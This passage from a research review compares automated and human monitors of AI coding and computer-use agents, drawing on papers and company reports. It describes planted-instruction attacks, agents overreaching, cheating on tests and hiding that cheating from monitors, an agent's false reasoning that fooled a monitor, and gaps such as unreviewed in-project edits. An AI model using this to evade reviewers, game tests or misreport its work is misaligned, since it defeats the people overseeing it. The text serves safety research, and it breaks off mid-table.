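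### Which actions get through

DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% of the harmful accidents and 68% of the irrelevant actions. The average weighted by category size is about 81%, higher than the 76.8% in the main comparison. Ning and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures.

The ranking is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect bad actions by comparing them with the task. A planted instruction is often recognisable from its wording, so a monitor could spot many of them without knowing what the user wanted. An irrelevant action can usually be detected only by comparing it with the task, and DeAction missed about a third of those. Irrelevant actions are the least harmful of the three types, since most just waste time. But an agent that was quietly pursuing something else might leave a similar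 record, with no suspicious text on the screen and no obvious damage.

DeAction also put only about half of the harmful accidents it caught in the right category. This matters when a person has to act on the flag, because an agent that obeyed an attacker calls for a different response from one that went too far when tidying up. The accidents that Ning and colleagues manufactured were not unusually easy to catch. DeAction flagged 72.5% of the non-attack misalignments in manufactured runs and 66.5% of those in ordinary runs.

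In one of its misses, DeAction approved an agent's actions because it had described the user's task too broadly. The user was trying to replicate a project, wanted to download its dataset, and told the agent that a document contained the necessary information. The agent downloaded the file. The document also contained a planted claim that the download required opening ten terminals (windows for typing commands), and the agent went on to open more terminals and repeat the download. DeAction's analysis described the user's objective as replicating the project and following the document's instructions, although the user had mentioned the document only as a source of information. The extra terminals fit this broader objective, so DeAction approved them.

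DeAction can also flag harmless actions by mistake. In one case, a user asked for a copy of a code project, and the agent closed a file-browsing window it didn't need. DeAction flagged this as counterproductive because the window might have been useful. Human annotators interpreted it as the agent clearing its workspace before opening a terminal.

### Tests with agents at work

Tests on labelled records measure whether a monitor spots a bad action, but not how its interventions affect the task. Ning and colleagues therefore also ran DeAction alongside working agents, using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant. On 50 tasks with planted instructions, DeAction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. For OpenCUA-72B, an open-source agent, the share fell from 32% to 2%, compared with 22% under either Task Shield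 or InferAct.

DeAction had little effect on success rates in ordinary tasks. Claude's fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, OpenAI's agent's rose from 26.0% to 30.7%, and OpenCUA-72B's barely changed. Yet DeAction flagged about 16% of the steps in these runs, which contained no attacks. Many of these flags were probably false alarms, since with the same underlying model DeAction wrongly flags about a quarter of the acceptable actions in MisActBench. The agents could still complete their tasks because they could propose another action after each flag. False alarms would be much more disruptive if every flag stopped the agent or called in a person.

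Ning and colleagues also report that 78% of flagged actions, across both sets of tasks, led to a corrected action. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because DeAction itself judged whether the new action was acceptable, and an agent could in principle pass this check with an action that only looked better.

### Monitors in use and newer designs

Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of *LlamaFirewall*, receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps, and its latest action and the reasoning behind it. It doesn't receive the raw tool results, which could contain instructions aimed at the monitor. Its prompt is lenient and allows actions that are related to the goal but not directly aligned with it, as well as any doubtful case.

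AlignmentCheck's prompt includes an example of a justification that the monitor should reject. A user asks for a summary of news about renewable energy, and the agent decides to read the user's private notes "to gather more context". In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijacked agents when it ran on Llama 4 Maverick, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of planted instructions, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but task completion fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. *The Task Shield* reports a larger reduction in successful attacks on the same benchmark with GPT-4o, from 47.7% to 2.1%, and a rise in task completion under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The two sets of results involve different agents, so they don't show which monitor is better.

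*LlamaFirewall* attributes part of AlignmentCheck's success to agents that state their motives openly, for instance by writing that they are transferring money because a website told them to. These results may not carry over to agents that conceal their motives, which a tricked agent has no reason to do.

A monitor can also correctly flag an agent for the wrong reason. In one of Meta's examples, an agent that was supposed to buy Halloween supplies followed a planted instruction and started listing apartments. Most of the monitor models gave the reason that apartments had nothing to do with the order. The answer from the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, also counts as a detection, even though the problem it cited was the way the agent was searching for products, which was part of the user's task.

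Microsoft's Task Adherence service also reads the conversation and descriptions of the agent's tools. It returns a true-or-false verdict, with a reason if it finds a risk. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares a call that would change their data plan. The service flags the call because the customer asked only for information. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025), the service also checks calls against the developer's instructions, such as a travel assistant's budget limit. Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives error rates. The examples are also easy, since the tool's name is usually enough to show the mismatch.

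*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a more demanding monitor, ProvenanceGuard, which requires evidence for each part of a tool call. The tool must help with some part of the request, and details such as the recipient and the amount must come from the request or from earlier results. If the request has several possible readings, the agent must not simply pick one. For example, a user who asks an agent to "handle" some overdue tickets may want it to pay them or to ask what to do, so ProvenanceGuard flags the payment.

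This guards against the excuse problem better than asking whether an action could serve the task. Paying the tickets could serve it, so a lenient monitor would probably allow the payment. ProvenanceGuard checks whether the context leaves room for any other reading. On the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, it missed 2.1% of misaligned cases on average across 11 underlying models, while a language model asked to judge the actions directly missed 44.3%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%, and ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs (13.0% compared with 31.2%). The gap between 2.1% and 18.7% shows the risk of relying on a single benchmark. She and colleagues study only agents that misunderstand the user or assume too much, not malicious behaviour.

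Other recent systems mainly check whether an action is authorised. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates an organisation's policy into formal rules and allows only actions that comply with them. Whether an action complies can depend on earlier actions or on permission the user has already given. *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a language model follow a written policy as a sequence of steps. It accepts the user's messages as evidence of what the user has chosen or agreed to, but requires a tool result to confirm facts, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Neither system needs to determine the agent's reason for acting, and an agent that misuses a permitted action could satisfy both.

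### The missing comparison

Ning and colleagues don't measure how much knowing the task helps a monitor, which would require running the same monitor on the same actions with and without the user's instruction. They vary how much history DeAction receives, which of its stages run and which models it uses, but they always include the instruction. Their comparison with Task Shield and InferAct tests different ways of using the task. InferAct's first stage works without the instruction, but its verdict depends on a second stage that receives it.

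*LlamaFirewall* offers the closest evidence on whether access to the user's goal helps a detector, in a remark about PromptGuard, a small model that scans text for attacks. The first version of PromptGuard tried to recognise attempts to redirect an agent without information about what the user or the application was trying to achieve. It raised too many false alarms, so Meta narrowed the second version to more explicit attacks and recommended AlignmentCheck, which has access to the user's goal, for the rest. This supports the view that such access reduces false positives. But *LlamaFirewall* gives no figures for the false alarms, and AlignmentCheck is also a far larger model than PromptGuard and reads the agent's reasoning.

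Even a test that removed the whole task would not isolate the purpose, because most requests in these benchmarks are instructions with no reason attached. The subtitle request is an exception, because the user gives a reason, which is to practise listening. That user still needs the video after the subtitles are made. Without the reason, a monitor might assume that the user only wanted a subtitle file, and deleting the video could look like tidying up. Removing the reason but keeping the instruction would test whether a monitor uses the reason.

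## Experiments on what automated reviewers are shown

Anthropic has run something close to the missing comparison. It gave one reviewer different parts of coding sessions and checked how its mistakes changed. The reviewer is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic published the results in March 2026. They are now relevant to many users because the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

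### Three versions of one reviewer

| What the classifier read | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Tool calls alone | It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for |
| Tool calls and the user's messages | Anthropic released this version |
| Tool calls, the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool results | It did worse on a test set of overreaching actions |

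Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, so the size of the differences is unknown.

The classifier missed more dangerous actions when it was shown the user's messages, as the suspicious hypothesis predicts. But it also stopped blocking actions that users had asked for, and a reviewer that blocks less across the board will miss more. In the credentials example, the monitor given the purpose also missed more, yet it performed better at an equal false-positive rate. Without false-positive rates for each variant, nobody can tell whether the user's messages made the classifier worse at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones or only made it less strict.

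The classifier's instructions also bias the result. It checks an action against a list of block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user has said. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under those instructions, the user's messages mostly permit actions and can rarely make one look suspicious. A reviewer instructed to estimate how often an honest agent would take the action during this task might use the same messages quite differently. The messages also contain instructions, corrections and approvals, along with any reason the user gave, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stated purpose.

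Anthropic offers two explanations for why the reviewer did worse when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results. A shorter transcript is easier to read, and it leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Only the second explanation concerns excuses. Anthropic also added both kinds of material at once, and tool results can be very long. If the test set was the 52 overreaching actions described below, each action would change the miss rate by almost two percentage points, so the poorer results could come from a handful of cases.

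Hiding the tool results prevents the classifier from checking whether the details of a tool call came from them. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number. The agent may have found the number in a list of the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. The classifier can't tell which, because the list would be in the tool results. ProvenanceGuard, the monitor that requires a source for each detail of a tool call, depends on this check. Anthropic accepts the loss because hiding the results keeps planted instructions away from the classifier.

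### Error rates of the released version

The released classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. If the filter decides to block the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| | False positives on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
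|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real actions come from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. In the 52 overreaching cases, either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The synthetic leaks, generated for the test, are attempts to send sensitive data to outside servers.

Anthropic calls the 17%, about nine of 52 actions, "the honest number". A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%. The rate could be higher for new cases, because the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, and Anthropic used the same set when deciding how strict to make the filter. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%. A file being sent to an unknown server is probably easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes too far, but the two sets also differ in that only the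 overreach cases are real.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how often agents take dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier blocks 83 of these. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable actions, so about one block in six is correct. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about one block in 49 is correct.

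If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as assumed above, the fast filter alone would block about 93 dangerous actions and nearly 8,500 acceptable ones. Adding the reasoning stage lets about ten more dangerous actions through but avoids some 8,100 false blocks. Most developers would accept that trade, especially since a blocked agent in auto mode learns the reason and can try another approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

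DeAction's two stages showed the same trade-off. In auto mode, both stages read identical material, so the second stage's extra misses must come from its different final instruction, which omits the order to err on the side of blocking and calls for careful reasoning. Anthropic's account of the misses suggests how that reasoning fails.

### When a request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's recorded history, although the user had never mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

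This is the most direct evidence that a principal's own words can lead a reviewer to excuse a bad action without help from the agent, because the classifier never reads the agent's messages. But the classifier's mistake was about what the user had permitted. Force-pushing may well have helped to clean up the pull request, so a check against the user's purpose would not have exposed the overreach. If the user had added "so that colleagues can follow the changes", the force-push might have looked even more reasonable, since a tidier history would help with that too.

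Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This is partly because people use short requests to authorise things they don't spell out. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, expects it to run the program. A classifier that required explicit mention of every step would block much ordinary work, as the version given only tool calls did.

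OpenAI's Codex records one kind of consent more narrowly. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex reviewer, a user can override a denial, but the override covers only that exact action and a single retry, which the reviewer still checks and can refuse again. Such an override leaves much less to interpret than "clean up the PR" does. However, it applies only after the reviewer has denied an action, whereas Anthropic's classifier erred by approving actions.

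### A reviewer that reads more

Codex's reviewer gets more material than Anthropic's. It reads the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the action that needs approval. It can also run read-only lookups, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. It never receives the agent's hidden chain of thought.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the underlying model. It approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic actions in which a planted instruction led the agent to run outside code or send data out, but this rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions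 and data tampering. According to the researchers, the reviewer allowed some of these additional actions mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and they often agreed with that rating.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but this difference doesn't show that letting a reviewer see the agent's updates does no harm. OpenAI's overreaching actions were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from sessions in which real people had made requests, often vague ones. The two reviewers also use different models and follow different policies. Even if the tests had been identical, the difference could be due to chance, because 9.7% lies inside the interval around Anthropic's figure.

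The false-positive rates are no easier to compare, because they depend on which actions are counted. OpenAI's reviewer denied 0.9% of the staff-approved requests it received, but it receives only requests to leave the sandbox. Across everything Codex did, it denied about 0.07% of actions. Anthropic's rate is 0.4%, so OpenAI's reviewer looks more than twice as strict as Anthropic's by the first measure and nearly six times as lenient by the second. Staff approvals are also an imperfect standard. Trębacz and colleagues observe that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of the reviewer's denials of staff-approved requests may have been correct.

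Both products would miss part of the test-suite problem regardless of what their reviewers read. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because users can review those edits through the project's history. Codex also lets the agent edit files in its workspace without review. In either product, a reviewer would see the upload of the settings file, but the agent could empty out the slow tests without review.

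Trębacz and colleagues don't report results for a version of Auto-review without the agent's updates, so evidence about how an agent's own explanations affect a reviewer has to come from experiments that hold the behaviour fixed and change only what the agent wrote about it.

### The same behaviour with and without reasons

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, ran such an experiment with models that had learned habits that conflicted with their written instructions. For instance, a model that habitually recommended immediate payoffs received principles that favoured long-term benefit. The models often followed their habits and wrote reasoning that made their choices seem to fit the instructions.

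A small monitor, Llama 3 8B, then judged whether each answer followed the principles, once with the reasoning and once without it. Howe and Carroll counted the answers that the monitor correctly flagged when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. Such cases occurred in all five settings, and their number rose as the models engaged in more motivated reasoning. The reasoning misled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases per setting.

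In one of those rare cases, the principles required the model to recommend the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate one. It argued that the user might not need the later reward in a year's time, and it cited a principle about helpfulness. The stronger monitor accepted this argument even though it had been shown the principles, because the model's reasoning had changed what they seemed to require. An agent could reinterpret a stated purpose in the same way, for example by explaining that "release daily" really means "remove whatever slows a release".

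The experiment's count leaves out any answers that the monitor judged correctly only because it had read the reasoning, so the net effect is unclear. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars. The monitor judged answers to questions, whereas an agent's reviewer has to judge actions.

They worried that developers would rely on small monitors because large ones cost too much. Developers have since put stronger models in this role, and auto mode's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model may not be enough, however. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar comparison with a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The monitor reads records of agents' work after the fact, and Anthropic ran it on incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The exercise prompts stated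 that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results.

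The prompt's false assurance was presumably present in both conditions. If so, the monitor still judged half of the actions to be wrong when it saw the principal's words without the agent's commentary, and adding the commentary reversed nearly all of those verdicts. This is the clearest sign that a principal's statement and an agent's justification affect a monitor differently. However, the actions all come from a single run, so they are far from independent evidence.

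This result may differ from Howe and Carroll's because of what each monitor could check. Their stronger monitor could compare a short answer with a short list of principles. Anthropic's monitor had to decide whether a network was real, and the agent had argued at length that it was not.

Two studies from 2026 examine the same question for reviewers that judge whether an agent completed its task. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine models as judges of web-browsing agents. It kept each agent's clicks and screenshots the same, changed only the written reasoning, and found that judges passed more failed tasks when the reasoning presented the work favourably. Every version contained reasoning, so a longer transcript can't explain this result, though it might explain the result of Anthropic's comparison for auto mode. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase in wrongly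 passed tasks from 7.5 to 3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) reports evidence on the other side from an experiment that randomly varied whether three judge models saw a coding agent's closing message along with its code changes. Li predicted that the message would lead the judges to accept more failed changes, but found no clear effect. The rate of wrong acceptances changed by −1.22, +0.24 and +0.73 percentage points for the three judges. The messages were the agents' ordinary ones, not rewritten to persuade a judge, and the judges could also read the code. An honest summary at the end of a session may therefore do little harm. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who show reviewers an agent's updates, as OpenAI does, but the result doesn't cover agents that are trying to defend a conclusion.

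Hiding the message doesn't make a judge reliable either. When Li's judges saw only the code, they wrongly accepted more failed changes from the more capable agents, apparently because those agents' failed changes look more like successful ones.

### Assurances in code review

Automated code review is a related case, because the reviewer often receives a description of a change along with the change itself. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six models to look for security flaws in 247 vulnerable files and in 250 files whose flaws developers had repaired. They kept the code the same and varied the prompt, which was neutral, suggested that the code had a flaw, or suggested that it had none. The table shows the share of files that each of three models flagged under the neutral prompt and under a firm assurance that the code was free of a particular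 kind of flaw. The shares for repaired files are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, with assurance | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, with assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

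The fall in detection looks most alarming for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three, but the high detection rates under the neutral prompt meant little because the models flagged nearly every file, repaired or not. With the assurance, they flagged fewer files of both kinds, and the gap between the flagging rates for vulnerable and repaired files widened for all six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grew from about 2 percentage points to about 21. The assurance seems to have raised the models' threshold for flagging a file without making them worse at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

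That distinction matters less when the person giving the assurance also wrote the code, because a dishonest author wants a reviewer that raises fewer alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues also report that misleading descriptions could get known flaws past working review tools, and that withholding the descriptions restored detection in every affected case. Such a description resembles an agent's justification because both come from the party under review.

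An assurance also makes a stronger claim than a purpose does. "This code is secure" gives the reviewer a verdict, whereas a reviewer told "so that engineers can release daily" still has to work out whether deleting a test is acceptable. The code-review results therefore can't show how much a plain purpose clause would sway a model. They do show that a sentence of context can change how readily a model raises an alarm, and that this change will look like an inability to detect flaws if a test reports only the misses.

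### What hiding the reasons loses

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes agents that had to complete a partly written program so that it passed its tests. Some cheated, for example by making the program skip the tests. OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the agents' actions with one that also read their chains of thought, and the second monitor caught far more of the cheating. The agents often stated their intent openly in their reasoning, writing things like "Let's hack". OpenAI expects the second monitor's advantage to grow as the work gets more complex, because a planted bug is very hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code and much easier to find if the agent mentions it.

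In a similar case among the hacking incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, eventually realised that they were real, and wrote about the harm. The monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 would have flagged the incident because of what the model wrote. It did not flag the record when the reasoning was removed, perhaps because the commands and their results alone didn't make the harm apparent. The table lists this incident with the others that Anthropic examined in depth and gives the share of actions that auto mode's classifier would have blocked.

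| Model in the incident | Monitor with the reasoning | Monitor without the reasoning | Auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | Did not flag it | Would have blocked 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported | Would have blocked 55% |

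Reading the reasoning made the monitor nearly useless in the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5 had written a false account of something the monitor could otherwise have judged from the record. It was the only thing that worked for the research model, which had written truthfully about something its actions didn't reveal. A monitor has no sure way to tell beforehand whether the reasoning it is about to read is truthful.

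Auto mode's 7% suggests that hiding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer is not enough. Anthropic thinks the research model's record may have looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block activities that such an exercise calls for. If so, the break-ins seemed acceptable because of the task, and the agent's reasoning played no part. Attacking computers, like reading the credentials file during a key rotation, is poor evidence of diversion when the task calls for it, so the reviewer needs to know which computers the principal meant the agent to attack.

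Agents can also stop mentioning their cheating in their reasoning. When OpenAI penalised agents during training for writing about cheating, they cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. A developer who uses an agent's reasoning to catch bad behaviour therefore has to be careful about also using it to train that behaviour away.

### Running two reviews

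A developer could treat an agent's reasoning as evidence of misconduct but never as an excuse for it. Two separate reviews achieve this if either can raise a flag and neither can cancel the other's. One reviewer reads only the actions and the principal's messages, and the other also reads the reasoning. In the incidents above, the review without reasoning would have flagged Mythos 5, and the review with reasoning would have flagged the research model.

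Anthropic describes its monitoring of models' actions and its monitoring of their reasoning as complementary. A model that conceals its reasoning may still take an action that breaks a block rule, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend chain-of-thought monitoring alongside Auto-review, which can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox.

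Adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example with 100,000 actions, the classifier missed 17 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked about 400 acceptable ones. If a second reviewer has the same 0.4% false-positive rate but makes its mistakes on different actions, it adds about 400 false alarms and can catch at most 17 more dangerous actions. That benefit would not justify the extra interruptions if every alarm stopped the agent. A second reviewer is easier to justify if it checks actions after they are taken, because a false alarm then takes some of an investigator's time but doesn't stop the agent. However, a review at that stage comes too late to stop a leak.

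This rule also gives an honest agent no credit for a good explanation. A more generous rule would credit explanations that the reviewer can confirm itself, such as a claim about what the setup guide lists. *Gaming the Judge* similarly calls for judges that verify an agent's claims against observable evidence. Such checks take time, and Auto-review's reviewer seldom makes them, although it can.

Developers can measure how much the second review adds. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report a monitor's performance when it reads only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. They also want at least one test scenario to involve biased reasoning, and want developers to list gains and losses for each scenario next to the overall figure. This breakdown matters because an average over many scenarios could show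 that reasoning helps a monitor while hiding a scenario, like the Mythos 5 case, in which the reasoning eliminated nearly every flag.

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has published comparisons of this kind since its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, Google DeepMind reports all three conditions, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a benchmark of covert sabotage. The companies use different tasks and measures, so we can't yet tell from their results how much reading the reasoning helps in general. The proposal also doesn't test the effect of a stated purpose, although each of the three conditions could be run with and without the principal's reason for the task with little extra effort.

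Agents' written reasoning may also be getting less useful to monitors. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still considers its reasoning legible and informative. If agents write down less of their reasoning, monitors will find fewer confessions and excuses, and will have to rely more on the agents' actions and the principal's stated purpose for the task.

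## Studies of human reviewers

The person who approves an agent's actions is often the principal, who set the task and already knows its purpose. Showing the purpose on the approval screen can therefore help only by reminding them of it when they decide on a particular command. Several recent studies suggest that people often approve commands with very little thought.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

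The largest of these studies appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

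Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed commands after the classifier, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Commands that look harmless to a model probably also look harmless to a hurried person.

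The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit probably caused the drop, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start.

The study didn't vary what testers saw about the purpose of the work, so it doesn't show whether printing the purpose next to the command would have helped. The testers presumably knew what they were working on, but that knowledge didn't make the command stand out to most of them. They also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unknown how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

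The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, also found that people are poor at noticing trouble. Only 8.6% of their 303 participants noticed when the agent they were working with was deceiving them.

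### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do and usually makes each step's purpose clearer. The difference may mean that people judge better when they can see an action's purpose. Alternatively, people may reject plans because they would have done the work differently, which has little to do with danger.

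Rejection rates alone can't show that people judge plans better than commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer looking only for danger would reject 0.1% of prompts, so people who reject 3% are rejecting far more than they need to, though they may still be rejecting the wrong ones. The two plans in five that people reject can't plausibly all be dangerous. Most must have had some other fault, and rejecting a plan before the work starts is an easy way to ask for a better one.

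Developers' own accounts mostly support the second reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer requested | 51% |
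| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The two reasons that involve obvious danger come last, but the others aren't all matters of taste. An agent that misunderstands the task is no longer serving its purpose, and one that changes more than requested is overreaching. Developers seem to compare the agent's work with what they wanted, and a plan is a convenient place to do that.

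That would help more with honest misunderstandings than with deliberate diversions, because an agent that meant to copy the settings file for its own purposes would have little reason to list that step in its plan.

Helping to plan an agent's work may not make people better at supervising it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants edited an agent's step-by-step plan for everyday tasks such as travel and currency transactions, then supervised the agent as it carried out the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that involvement in planning does not lead people to trust an agent appropriately.

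The survey also suggests that care in one kind of review doesn't carry over to another. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful. Among them, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, in case heavier users both hear of more problems and approve more actions. All of these answers are self-reports from volunteers.

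Developers who habitually inspected diffs, which show a change line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or attempts to read secret files. This may only be because careful people both inspect diffs and catch dangerous actions, but having something concrete to look at may also make it easier to pay attention.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise tasks but permission prompts cover single operations, so a record of forty-seven approvals may not show what they were leading to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed developers, who said they consider whether an action fits the task, as well as its risk and scope. The developers also had trouble seeing what their agents were doing, which makes that fit hard to judge.

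### Approving actions with the goals in view

People can know the goals of a task and still approve actions that go beyond them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach. One group approved or refused each action, while a second group decided only on those that the model Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged for human attention.

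| Action beyond the stated goals | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by people who saw the model's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
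| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% |

The phone call fits the suspicious hypothesis best. It clearly serves the trip, nobody asked for it, and nearly everyone allowed it. But insurance and a lounge pass serve the trip too, and most people in the first group refused both. Participants seem to have considered both whether an action would help and what it would cost them, and the phone call costs almost nothing.

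Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan labels actions by the assigned goals, which can differ from what a participant would be happy to allow. A principal who approves a phone call has authorised it, even if it was never part of the task. This argument is weaker for private messages, which about a third of the first group let the assistant read.

The model did much better at recognising which actions went beyond the task. Given the participant's task and a neutral description of each action, it referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, along with only three of the 11 required ones. Overreach got through in this arrangement only because the people who received those referrals approved 46% of it. The test covered one model making one decision on each of 18 scripted actions, so it is weak evidence about error rates in general.

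A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Considering limits beforehand did little to prevent overreach when people put off the decision.

All of Yan's participants knew the goals. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing what happens when reviewers don't know them, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

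| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
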